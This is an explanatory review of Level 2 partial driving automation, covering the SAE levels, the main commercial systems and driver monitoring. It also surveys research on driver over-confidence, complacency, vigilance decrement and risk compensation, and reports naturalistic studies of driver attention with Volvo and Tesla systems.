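# Partial driving automation: driver over-confidence, fatigue and the risk of a crash

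## What partial automation does and what it leaves to the driver

Partial driving automation continuously steers an ordinary car and controls its speed while the driver keeps watching the road. Engineers call it Level 2 on a six-level scale of driving automation. It has become common in the United States. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, cites a count by regulators and carmakers of 2023 model-year vehicles from companies that represent 80% of the US passenger fleet. Of those vehicles, 54% had lane centering, the steering part of partial automation.

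The effect of partial automation on safety is hard to work out because the system changes what the driver does as well as how the car moves. A driver with less to do may watch the road less closely, but may also get less tired, and tired drivers are more likely to crash.

### Speed, gap and lane position

Partial automation combines adaptive cruise control with lane centering. Adaptive cruise control holds a speed that the driver sets. Behind a slower vehicle, it brakes or eases off to keep a set gap, then accelerates again once the lane clears. Lane centering adds steering, making small, constant corrections to keep the car in the middle of its lane.

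The 2022 Ford described in the NTSB report uses radar units and a camera behind the windshield to detect lane lines and other vehicles. Satellite positioning and a detailed map identify the stretch of road the car is on. A sensor in the steering detects whether the driver is turning the wheel, and a second camera, on the steering column, tracks the driver's eyes and head. The system switches on only if lane markings are visible on both sides, the car is centered between them, and the driver is looking ahead with a hand on the wheel.

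Above 65 mph, adaptive cruise control in these Fords does not slow down for a stationary vehicle, meaning one that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this deliberately because, at long range, the sensors can mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge abutment for a stopped car, and braking hard for one of these would endanger the vehicles behind. Volvo's online manual *Pilot Assist conditions and limitations* warns that, at high speed, the company's system may also misinterpret a stationary line of traffic and not slow down.

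### The driver's share

The driver does everything else: watching the traffic, spotting hazards, judging whether the car's steering and speed suit the conditions, and taking over at once when they don't. Taking over at once is the hard part because only some failures trigger a chime and a message. If the system has not detected a stopped car ahead, for example, it will not alert the driver.

SAE International, the engineering body behind the Level scale, says in its chart of the levels, "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged" (reprinted in SAE Update, 2022). A driver who stops paying attention is still the driver, because SAE assigns the roles by the system's design and not by what people do.

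Carmakers try to hold drivers to this role through driver monitoring, which uses sensors to judge whether the driver is attentive. The simpler kind checks whether the driver's hands are on the wheel. In the 2022 Fords, the mode that requires hands on the wheel shows a first warning after 15 seconds without steering input. A camera tracks the driver's eyes. If the driver looks away from the road for five continuous seconds, the car gives an alert, then louder and more insistent ones, and eventually brakes. But the NTSB found that a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds reset the five-second timer, so a driver could in principle look away about 96% of the time without triggering an alert.

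### Levels, crash avoidance and driverless cars

SAE set out the full scale in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

| Level | SAE's name | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most, warnings and momentary help | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steering or speed, continuously | Does the rest and supervises |
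| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steering and speed, continuously | Supervises constantly and takes over as needed |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | All of the driving, under set conditions | Takes over on request |
| 4 | High driving automation | All of the driving, under set conditions, including a safe stop if something fails | Nothing while the system is on |
| 5 | Full driving automation | All of the driving, wherever a person could drive | Nothing |

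A level describes the feature in use at a given moment, not the car. The same car can be at Level 0 on a side street, at Level 1 with adaptive cruise control on, and at Level 2 a minute later.

In the safety debate, the distinction between partial automation and crash avoidance systems causes the most trouble. Crash avoidance systems, such as automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention, warn or act only when danger appears. SAE leaves them off its scale of automation because they intervene only momentarily. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reports in a news release, IIHS (2024), that most drivers leave crash avoidance features on all the time, since they are unobtrusive until something goes wrong, but only occasionally turn on partial automation, which then works constantly.

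Partial automation and automatic emergency braking usually come in the same car, so the benefits of one are easily attributed to the other, but they are separate systems. A driver of the 2022 Ford could turn off emergency braking and keep using partial automation, and emergency braking also protected drivers who never used partial automation. Emergency braking does not reliably respond to the stationary vehicles that partial automation can miss. Ford told the NTSB that at high speed, at night, with other cars maneuvering nearby, it would not expect current radar-and-camera braking systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake.

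TechSpot contrasts Tesla's Level 2 system with Waymo's taxis, which are at Level 4 and carry no human driver, though they stay within mapped areas. Nobody in a Waymo has to supervise the driving, so the problem of the inattentive supervisor applies to Level 2 and not to these taxis.

### The main products

Tesla has sold two partial automation systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Autopilot combined adaptive cruise control with lane keeping, which Tesla calls Autosteer. Tesla discontinued Autopilot in January 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026). The change applied to new American cars, and European buyers still got the basic version, according to Edmunds' *Tesla Kills Autopilot in the United States*. Americans who want more than adaptive cruise control now subscribe to Full Self-Driving (Supervised),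 which handles intersections, traffic lights and lane changes on ordinary streets. It is still Level 2, and Tesla's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, requires the driver to be ready to take over at all times.

California's motor vehicle regulator found Tesla's names "Autopilot" and the original "Full Self-Driving" misleading, as it recounts in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla added "Supervised" to "Full Self-Driving" after the regulator brought its case. In Europe, Tesla replaced the name with "Tesla Assisted Driving" after the German transport ministry objected to it, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*.

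Ford and General Motors designed their systems for hands-free driving on roads they have mapped. *Designed for Trust* (Ford, 2026) reports 1.2 million vehicles with BlueCruise worldwide, and *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today* (GM, 2026) reports nearly 750,000 with Super Cruise. Volvo's Pilot Assist requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Nissan sells a hands-on version of ProPILOT Assist and a more advanced version, 2.1, that allows hands-off driving on some freeways.

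| System | Maker | Hands | Roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Tesla | On the wheel | Meant for multi-lane roads with clear markings |
| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Tesla | Steering prompt only when the cabin camera lacks a clear view of hands and arms | Any road |
| BlueCruise | Ford | Free on mapped highways, on the wheel elsewhere | Hands-free on 130,000 miles of highway in the US and Canada |
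| Super Cruise | GM | Free | Mapped roads only: divided highways and some secondary roads |
| Pilot Assist | Volvo | On the wheel | Roads with visible lane markings |
| ProPILOT Assist | Nissan | On the wheel; version 2.1 free on some mapped freeways | Mainly highways |

Every system in the table is Level 2, including the hands-free ones. A driver using Super Cruise with hands off the wheel has the same duty to watch the road as a Volvo driver with both hands on it. Ford and GM both plan versions for 2028 that would let drivers look away, which would change the driver's role.

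### One highway trip

Suppose a driver leaves the city at dusk for a three-hour highway drive in a car with a hands-free system similar to the 2022 Ford's. She merges by hand, moves into the middle lane and turns the system on.

Partial automation keeps the car centered in its lane and holds its distance from the car ahead more steadily than most people do. The IIHS associates adaptive cruise control with longer following distances, less tailgating and fewer lane changes. In theory, lane centering could also work better than lane departure prevention, because it acts before the car starts to drift. If nothing else changed, this steadier control should lower the risk of a crash.

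But after twenty minutes without a mistake by the car, she begins to look at the navigation screen more often and for longer. Over-confidence, complacency or vigilance decrement could explain this. Over-confidence is the belief that the system can handle more than it can. Complacency is checking the system less often than its real failure rate warrants. Vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's ability to detect rare signals the longer they watch for them. A driver who can recite the manual's warnings from memory has little or no over-confidence, but she could still become complacent or less vigilant. Then the car ahead swerves, revealing a stalled vehicle. At 70 mph she travels about 100 feet per second, so she covers about 500 feet in the five seconds her car allows before its first alert.

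In a traffic jam, the system takes over most of the tedious work of creeping forward. This may well reduce the driver's active fatigue, which is tiredness from sustained effort. Ford promises "less stressful" driving, Volvo promises less effort, and SAE Update lists stress and monotony among the common themes of carmakers' advertising. These are sales claims rather than measurements, but it is reasonable to think that a less tired driver might react better to whatever happens next.

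Beyond the jam the road is dark and nearly empty, and she has almost nothing to do. Passive fatigue is tiredness from having too little to do. Sleepiness is the drive to fall asleep. Lost sleep or a late hour causes it, and monotony makes it apparent. It is unclear whether the system leaves her more or less alert here, because it has removed the small tasks that might have kept her alert but has also saved her an hour of effort in the jam. If she does nod off, lane centering may keep the car in its lane for a few seconds when an ordinary car would have left the road. But the driver camera in the 2022 Fords monitors for distraction, not drowsiness. Ford's separate drowsiness alert relies on variations in steering, so it can work only while the driver is steering.

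The system can also affect a driver's risk by prompting trips she might otherwise have taken by train or put off until morning. More miles mean more chances to crash, even if each mile is safer. Tesla markets its system to people for whom such extra trips matter a great deal. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a company video of a 93-year-old woman in San Diego who uses the system to run errands and visit her family. Some of those trips might not happen without it, and she still has to supervise every one of them.

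### Attention, crash rates and crash totals

People who argue about partial automation are often asking different questions. One is whether drivers pay less attention with the system on, which a camera in the car can largely answer. Another is whether they crash more. Drivers who pay less attention may not crash more, because the system might prevent more crashes than the inattention causes, or because they might look away mostly when the road is empty and little can go wrong.

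Partial automation raises the risk of a crash if drivers have more crashes per mile with the system on than they would have had without it, on the same roads and at the same hours. Nobody can directly observe the crash rate they would have had without it, and drivers tend to switch the system on where driving is already easy.

Whether total crashes rise is a broader matter still, since it takes in all the driving that people do:

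total crashes = (crash rate on × miles on) + (crash rate off × miles off)

The system can change every term, including the crash rate when it is off. A driver who leaves the highway rested may do better driving the last few streets by hand, but one who has grown used to lane centering may do worse. A count of crashes with the system on would miss both effects.

Partial automation can lower the number of crashes per mile and still raise the total, as an invented example shows. Suppose a group of drivers covers 10 million miles a year and has one crash per million miles, or 10 crashes. They get partial automation, use it for 6 million of those miles, and crash 10% less often per mile while it is on. The total falls to 9.4. If the easier driving also leads them to drive another 1.5 million miles, all with the system on, the total rises to 10.75. Whether that is a bad result depends partly on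 how valuable the extra trips were and how people would otherwise have made them.

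## Why a driver might pay less attention

The driver on the highway trip may have looked at her navigation screen more because of over-confidence, complacency or vigilance decrement, or because she judged that she could do so safely. Researchers developed these explanations long before partial automation became common, mostly by studying seat belts, brakes, radar operators and pilots. The explanations differ on which drivers will stop watching the road, when they will stop, and what would help.

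### Risk compensation

Risk compensation is taking more risk because a safety measure makes the activity feel safer. A driver who feels safer may trade some of that safety for something else she wants, such as a quicker trip or a look at her phone. Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, credits Lester Lave and W. E. Weber with first analyzing road safety rules this way in 1970, and the economist Sam Peltzman with developing the approach more fully in 1975.

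Peltzman studied the safety features that the US government made compulsory in the mid to late 1960s. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists these as seat belts for all occupants, a steering column that absorbs energy, a windshield that resists penetration, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. These features make a crash less harmful to the people in the car, so Peltzman expected drivers to drive fast more often. He concluded that more deaths among people outside the cars had offset the lives saved inside them. The result he stated most confidently, quoted in Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate." He was more tentative about the reason, calling the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking" in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975).

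Peltzman had good reason to be tentative, because he relied on national trends in deaths, which depend on much more than drivers' willingness to take risks. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that other researchers had found that seat belts and the new designs substantially reduced deaths among occupants in crashes. Peltzman could still be right, since seat belts could save people in crashes while also leading drivers to crash more often. But drivers would have had to become much more reckless to cancel the benefit, which is a lot to infer from national trends.

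In his theory of risk homeostasis, the psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed that each person has a target level of risk, which is the amount they will accept in return for the benefits of driving the way they do. They compare the risk they perceive with this target and adjust their driving, much as a thermostat turns the heating up or down. According to the theory, if a safety measure leaves the target unchanged, drivers will eventually take enough extra risk to cancel out its entire safety benefit.

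*Improved safety through improved technical measures*, by Aschenbrenner and Biehl, describes a trial of anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis. These brakes stop the wheels from locking under hard braking. Drivers were assigned at random to taxis with or without them, so careful drivers could not end up in one group by choice. From 1981 to 1983, the two groups crashed at about the same overall rate, though in different kinds of crashes. The researchers then studied the drivers' behavior and attitudes in 1985 and 1986 and identified six ways in which drivers compensated for the brakes, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

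The trial is good evidence that anti-lock brakes did not have the large benefit suggested by test-track results, but it is weaker evidence for Wilde's explanation. The data on behavior came from years after the crashes. An earlier analysis had predicted that anti-lock brakes on every German car would prevent 10% to 15% of severe crashes, and a trial with one city's taxi drivers could easily miss an effect of that size. Safety equipment can also prevent fewer crashes than expected for reasons unrelated to risk-taking. TRL, a British transport research laboratory, found more accidents among older men and women who drove cars with anti-lock brakes, including those who understood the system. One explanation it considered was that younger men tend to be stronger, and so better able to use the brakes as intended.

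The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, tested whether drivers take more risks when their cars have anti-lock brakes. It lent drivers instrumented cars for two months, with anti-lock brakes for one month and without them for the other. NHTSA found no significant change in speed, following distance, acceleration, lane changes or passing. However, a month may be too short for drivers to learn what the brakes can do, and people may drive more carefully than usual in a car full of sensors.

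So drivers can compensate for a safety measure, but they do not use up all of its benefit as reliably as Wilde's theory predicts. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), a study of taxi drivers, noted that researchers knew little about which safety measures lead to behavioral adaptation, another name for compensation. Drivers probably have to notice a measure before they compensate for it. A driver feels no effect from a padded instrument panel until she hits it, and anti-lock brakes act only when she brakes hard. Partial automation works the whole time it is on, and it frees the driver's eyes and perhaps her hands. She may value that freedom more than a little extra speed. The studies of brakes may therefore understate how much drivers will compensate for partial automation.

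### Complacency and trust

Much of the laboratory work on complacency comes from aviation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. For some people, the routine detected the same share of malfunctions throughout, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

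After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its misses than people with the variable one. Some of the constant routines had performed poorly all along, so a good track record can't be the only thing that leads people to stop checking. People may have stopped just because they had no reason to change their opinion of the routine.

When people only had to monitor the routine, they caught its misses very efficiently, however reliable it was. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on having other work to do. In a partially automated car, the other work is more likely to be using a phone or eating than managing fuel, and drivers choose most of it themselves.

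Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also covers automation bias, in which people follow a computer's bad advice or fail to act because it gave no advice. Training and instructions did not prevent this bias either. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that both problems depend heavily on where people direct their attention.

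People's beliefs about a system still matter because they affect how much people trust it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior. For example, a driver might trust the system but leave it off because she enjoys driving. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust, which is much the same as over-confidence, leads people to use a system where they shouldn't, while distrust leads them to reject useful help.

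Lee and See also ask how specific a person's trust is. A driver of the 2022 Ford might correctly think her car is very good at staying in its lane and following moving traffic. If she has only one overall level of trust, she will probably also trust it to stop for a stationary car at 70 mph, which it isn't designed to do. Trust that is right on average can still be badly wrong in the few situations that matter most, so it also needs to change from moment to moment, for instance when the lane markings fade.

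Experience corrects this slowly. Suppose one system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles on average and another every 10,000 miles. If the mistakes come at random, a driver has a 37% chance of covering her first 1,000 miles without such a mistake in the worse system and a 90% chance in the better one. A month or two of trouble-free driving is therefore weak evidence of which system she has.

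But trusting people are not always more careless. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4% of failures when reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the circumstances. This is a single surprising result, but it is a reason not to assume that a driver who praises her car has stopped watching it.

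### How much checking is enough

A driver should probably check a reliable system less often than an unreliable one. The hard part is working out how much less.

Suppose that failures arrive at random and that the driver looks up at regular intervals. Each look costs her something, if only an interruption to whatever else she is doing. A failure that starts between two looks goes unnoticed, on average, for half the interval, and assume for now that the harm grows steadily while it does. Then:

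cost per hour = (cost of a look ÷ interval) + (failures per hour × harm per hour unnoticed × interval ÷ 2)

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second term larger. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives:

best interval = √(2 × cost of a look ÷ (failures per hour × harm per hour unnoticed))

If failures become ten times rarer, the best interval between looks grows by a factor of the square root of ten, or about 3.2. A driver who was right to look up every 2 seconds should now look up every 6.3 seconds, which is 68% less often. If she instead looks up 90% less often, once every 20 seconds, she has a tenth as many failures but takes ten times as long to notice each one. Failures then go unnoticed for the same total time as before, so the better system makes her no safer, as Wilde would predict.

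A driver who looks up every 6.3 seconds at 70 mph travels more than 600 feet between looks, which should sound alarming. On a highway, a delay in looking up often does no harm until it is too late to brake, so a driver who assumes that harm grows steadily with the delay can misjudge the risk.

Suppose a driver has 4 seconds to prevent a crash after the first visible sign of trouble. She catches every failure in time if she looks every 4 seconds, half of them if she looks every 8 seconds, and a tenth if she looks every 40 seconds. Looking more often than every 4 seconds gains her nothing. The best interval therefore stays at 4 seconds even when failures become ten times rarer, as long as the expected harm from a failure arising in any 4-second stretch outweighs the effort of one look. That will usually be true, because a highway crash does great harm and a glance takes little effort.

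If a system becomes ten times more reliable, the driver might be justified in checking 68% less, or no less at all, depending on how quickly a failure turns into a crash. In neither case can she cut her checking in proportion to the fall in failures. She is complacent if she checks less than the justified amount. In practice, she could also vary her checking with the road, watching constantly in heavy traffic and less on an empty straight.

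A driver who considers only harm to herself will check less often than one who also considers the people she might hit. In the steady-harm example, if she counts half of the total harm, her best interval between checks is 41% longer than if she counted all of it. Her checking may be sensible given the harm she counts and still endanger everyone else, as with the drivers in Peltzman's theory.

A standard like this matters because people often call an operator complacent only after something has gone wrong. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned, and then ran aground. If the only evidence that the crew was complacent is that they missed the failure, complacency can't explain why they missed it. The crew would have escaped criticism for the same habits if the voyage had gone well, and they could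 still have missed something even if they had checked at the best possible rate.

Comparing how often people check with the best rate of checking avoids this circularity. Bagheri and Jamieson did this for a flight simulation in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. In their model, as in the 4-second example, the best checking strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. They applied the model to data from earlier experiments and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently but became more efficient over time. They argued that this did not fit with complacency as the cause of the participants' poor performance.

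Complacency is therefore measurable, but some of the best-known evidence for it may show something else. Whether the evidence shows complacency also depends on the penalties a researcher sets in the model, and a miss in a simulator has almost no consequences for a volunteer.

### Vigilance and underload

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, yet they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, as the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts. Mackworth built a clock-like device whose pointer moved in regular steps, and asked observers to report its occasional double steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly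 over the rest of the two-hour session. In later experiments by other researchers, at least half of the final loss came within the first 15 minutes.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) applied this finding to people who supervise automated factories and aircraft. She wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Her claim is too strong. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, shows results from three laboratories in which people still detected more than half of the signals after 80 minutes or longer. Their attention did decline, however, and missing a quarter or more of the hazards on a highway would be disastrous.

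The central irony Bainbridge describes is that a company installs automation because it does a job better than a person, then asks a person to check that it is doing the job properly. A driver is better placed to check than a factory operator because she can see the road and judge the car's path, although she can't see what the car has detected.

Bainbridge also doubted that forcing operators to keep a log would make them pay attention, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." Similarly, a driver could nudge the steering wheel at each reminder without paying attention to the road.

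A driver might miss more hazards as time passes for several reasons. She may become worse at telling hazards from harmless shapes, which psychologists call a loss of sensitivity. She may tell them apart as well as before but want more evidence before she reacts, which is called a shift in criterion. Or she may stop paying attention to the road, by looking away or thinking about something else.

The National Academies chapter reports that the decline often comes from a shift in criterion, perhaps because people learn how rare the signals are. Some of the decline would then be a reasonable adjustment, but much less so on a road, where a miss can kill someone and a needless tap on the brakes usually does little harm. Psychologists still dispute how often sensitivity falls as well. In many experiments, people raise so few false alarms that the number can hardly drop. A shift in criterion then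 reduces only the correct detections, which looks like a loss of sensitivity.

It is uncertain how well these experiments apply to driving. The three laboratories presented about 30 signals an hour, far more often than a driver has to intervene with a good partial automation system, and people generally detect rare signals less well. But a stopped truck is easier to see than a double step on a dial. The National Academies chapter also describes experiments with 6 to 36 sources of signals, in which performance hardly declined over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout. Driving on a busy road may be more like those experiments than like watching Mackworth's clock.

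Another possible cause is underload, which means having too little to do to perform well. Young and Stanton propose in *Attention and automation* that a person's capacity for attention shrinks to fit an easier task. If so, a driver whose car does most of the driving has less attention available, and an emergency may demand more than she has. Unlike passive fatigue, this could happen to a driver who is not tired.

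In *Malleable attentional resources theory*, Young and Stanton tested the idea that a driver's capacity for attention shrinks when her mental workload falls. They used a driving simulator with four levels of automation, measured drivers' spare attention with a secondary task, and recorded their eye movements. Some levels of automation clearly reduced mental workload, and Young and Stanton took the eye movements as support for their theory. A driver who has to look at the secondary task for longer to get the same amount done may have less capacity, but she may also be taking her time because the car is doing the driving. It is hard to rule that out from eye movements alone.

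### Telling the explanations apart

Compensation requires a choice, over-confidence requires a false belief, and a loss of vigilance requires neither. Complacency is harder to place, because a driver might check too little out of over-confidence or simply because something else has taken her attention. The explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | When the driver pays less attention | What should help |
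|---|---|---|
| Risk compensation | When the road seems safe and she has something better to do | Making inattention more costly or less convenient |
| Over-confidence | In situations where she overestimates the system | Accurate information, or seeing the system fail |
| Vigilance decrement | As time on watch grows, even if she is informed and trying | Breaks, interruptions and feedback |
| Underload | When the system leaves her very little to do | Giving her more of the driving |

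If every driver understood perfectly what her car can and can't do, over-confidence would disappear. Risk compensation would remain, because a driver who knows exactly how much safer the system makes her can still decide to give up that added safety by using her phone. It might even increase among people who had previously distrusted the system. A driver's attention could also still fade after half an hour on an empty road.

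Better manuals, more accurate product names and lessons at the dealership are worth having, since a driver who doesn't know that her car may not respond to a stationary vehicle has little reason to watch for one. But they would solve only part of the problem. Mackworth found that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect on the decline in their performance, while a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on how they were doing could reduce or eliminate it. An alert from the car might help for the same reason as the telephone call, even if the driver learns nothing about the system from it.

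Cameras in ordinary cars can record when drivers look away, but they can't show whether the reason is over-confidence, boredom or a deliberate decision to take the risk. To find out, researchers would have to vary something, such as what drivers know about the system, how long they drive, or the penalty for missing a hazard.

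## What drivers do when the system is on

Most of what researchers know about how drivers behave with partial automation comes from naturalistic studies, in which cameras and sensors record ordinary trips without an experimenter in the car. The recordings show where drivers look, whether their hands are on the wheel, and whether they are doing a secondary task (anything other than driving, such as using a phone or eating).

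These studies record real habits, but drivers tend to turn the system on where driving is already easy, and they might look away more often there anyway. Morando found in *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation* that drivers' glances depend closely on the lighting and whether they are following another car, as well as on automation. To isolate the system's effect, researchers would have to compare driving with it on and off on the same roads and in the same traffic. None of the road studies fully does this, though some come much closer than others.

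### A month in a Volvo

The IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent Volvo S90 sedans with Pilot Assist to volunteers in the Boston area for four weeks each. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reported on ten of the volunteers. The longer they used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel.

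*Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (IIHS, 2020) reports that after a month with Pilot Assist, the drivers studied were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. The IIHS later found errors in the video coding, recoded all the video and raised the figure to 17. Its correction describes 17 as a comparison with the start of the study, but *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) gives 17.4 relative to manual driving and 9.55 relative to the first two weeks.

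Both ratios make the behavior sound more dramatic than it was. In the last two weeks, the drivers had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of the time with Pilot Assist on, against 0.6% when they drove manually. The analysis covers only about an hour of driving with Pilot Assist in those weeks, so 6.2% is less than four minutes in total across ten drivers. Drivers let go of the wheel more often with the system on, but the exact multiple is uncertain because the confidence interval for the ratio of 17.4 runs from about 3 to 88.

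The 2024 paper added two more groups, for a total of 29 drivers and about 8,600 miles. Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice between groups. Group A drove before the updates, group B after the first, which kept lane centering on more continuously, and group C after the second, which made the reminder to hold the wheel more urgent. The researchers counted as distracted any driver who was holding or using a phone, operating the car's screen or buttons, eating, grooming, reading or reaching for something. They analyzed only highway driving above 25 mph.

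| Group | Weeks | Hours with Pilot Assist on | Time distracted, manual driving | Time distracted, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 1–2 | 1.6 | 12.1% | 5.7% |
| A | 3–4 | 1.0 | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 1–2 | 2.4 | 12.8% | 7.4% |
| B | 3–4 | 0.6 | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 1–2 | 18.0 | 15.2% | 31.8% |
| C | 3–4 | 7.9 | 18.7% | 33.7% |

In the first two weeks, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist on, but in the last two weeks all three groups were distracted more often with it than without it. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports the increase for all three groups without limiting it to the last two weeks. Over the whole month, weighted by hours, group A was distracted for about 11% of its time with Pilot Assist and 14% of its manual driving, and group B for 11% and 12%.

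Group B's increase to 24.7% is based on 36 minutes of driving. The 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes, nearly all spent eating, grooming or doing similar tasks, so a few long meals could account for the increase.

The evidence from Group C is much better, because its members did 26 of the study's 31.5 hours of driving with Pilot Assist. They were distracted for 32% of the time with Pilot Assist on and 17% of the time when driving manually, but they varied so much that the difference was statistically significant only in the first two weeks.

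The researchers did not code glances, so it is also unclear how much of this distraction took drivers' eyes off the road. Members of group C held a phone for 9% of all their driving time but typed on it or otherwise manipulated it for only 0.5%, and a driver can hold a phone while watching the road.

The study compared manual and assisted driving only on highways, but it did not match the traffic, the time of day or the stretch of road. Manual driving probably included more merging and heavy traffic, which give drivers good reason to avoid distractions. Adaptive cruise control offers a partial check on this, because drivers also tend to choose it for easy stretches. With adaptive cruise control alone, group C was distracted about 18% of the time, much the same as in manual driving. If easy roads explained the extra distraction with Pilot Assist, some of it should have appeared with adaptive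 cruise control too. Relieving the driver of steering seems to have made the difference, at least in this group.

### Where Tesla drivers look

MIT researchers have studied Tesla drivers' glances in more detail. In *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2020) examined moments when drivers chose to switch Autopilot off. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* uses 290 such moments on highways, none of them emergencies. Drivers' glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on, and fewer of those glances were related to driving.

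These drivers' extra glances off the road "were not compensated by longer glances ahead," the researchers wrote in a passage quoted by ScienceAlert.

Comparing the seconds before and after a switch keeps the driver, road, light and most of the traffic the same, so the two conditions match much more closely than in the Volvo study. But a driver who has just taken over usually has a reason to look ahead, such as an exit or a slow truck. She may be watching the road more closely than in ordinary manual driving, which would exaggerate the difference.

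*Visual attention and steering wheel control* also covers the moment when drivers turn Autopilot on, using data from 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways. Immediately afterward, their glances downward and to the center of the dashboard rose above 18%, and the proportion of hands-free driving increased by 32%. Some of those glances may have been to check that Autopilot was working. Vigilance decrement takes minutes, so it can't explain an immediate change. The owners seem to have waited for Autopilot to take over before they looked away or let go of the wheel, which fits risk compensation better.

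In another study, ten people drove a Tesla Model S for a week on their usual commute along a busy interstate. They spent 74% of their glance time on the road ahead and 13% on the instrument panel. With Autopilot on, their individual glances and their longest periods with their eyes off the road were both longer. Driving the usual commute kept the road roughly constant but not the traffic, because the drivers could use Autopilot as much or as little as they liked.

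### Owners and newcomers

Drivers who borrow a car with partial automation may behave differently from those who have owned one for a year. Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, analyzed a sample of each, both from the Washington, D.C. area. The owners came from a 12-month study of 50 privately owned cars of various makes, and the analysis used data from 30 of those cars, according to a fact sheet by the motoring organization AAA (2020). The borrowers were 120 people who each drove one of ten loaned cars for four weeks, in a trial described in NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*.

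For each sample of an owner driving with the system on, the researchers chose a sample of the same driver with the system available but off, matched by day of the week, time of day and speed. For the newcomers, they used driving above 40 mph on roads with visible lane markings, without further matching.

Owners and newcomers showed opposite results on speeding. Owners made errors of judgment, a category that includes driving at least 10 mph over the limit, in 17.5% of samples with the system off and 11% with it on. Newcomers sped significantly more often with the system on. The matching could easily produce this pattern even if experience does not make drivers more careful. Newcomers may have turned the system on when the road was open and they were already driving fast. The owners' samples were matched by speed but not by road, so the fall in speeding may mean that owners used the system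 on roads with higher limits.

The results on secondary tasks are more consistent. Klauer, Dunn and colleagues found in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?* that drivers did secondary tasks more often, and for a larger share of the time, when partial automation was on than when it was available but off. A smaller analysis of 148 samples from 19 of the owners found that, with driver assistance on, they spent more time looking away from the road and were more likely to browse on their phones.

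Another analysis covered both owners and newcomers and divided their driving into three phases by how long they had used partial automation: under three hours, three to eight hours, and over eight hours. Drivers did risky secondary tasks more often with each phase, but only while the system was on. This is some of the best evidence that the system itself changes behavior, because if drivers had merely grown used to the car or forgotten about the cameras, they should have become more distracted when driving manually too.

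In the Volvo study, the odds of drivers being distracted while driving manually rose by 39% in group A and 53% in group C between the first and second halves of the month. Some of the change over the month was therefore unrelated to Pilot Assist.

### Evidence that drivers keep watching

The main opposing evidence also comes from MIT. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, Lex Fridman and his colleagues asked whether Autopilot users still notice trouble in time, whatever their eyes and hands are doing. They called this functional vigilance, which includes judging when to use Autopilot as well as spotting problems.

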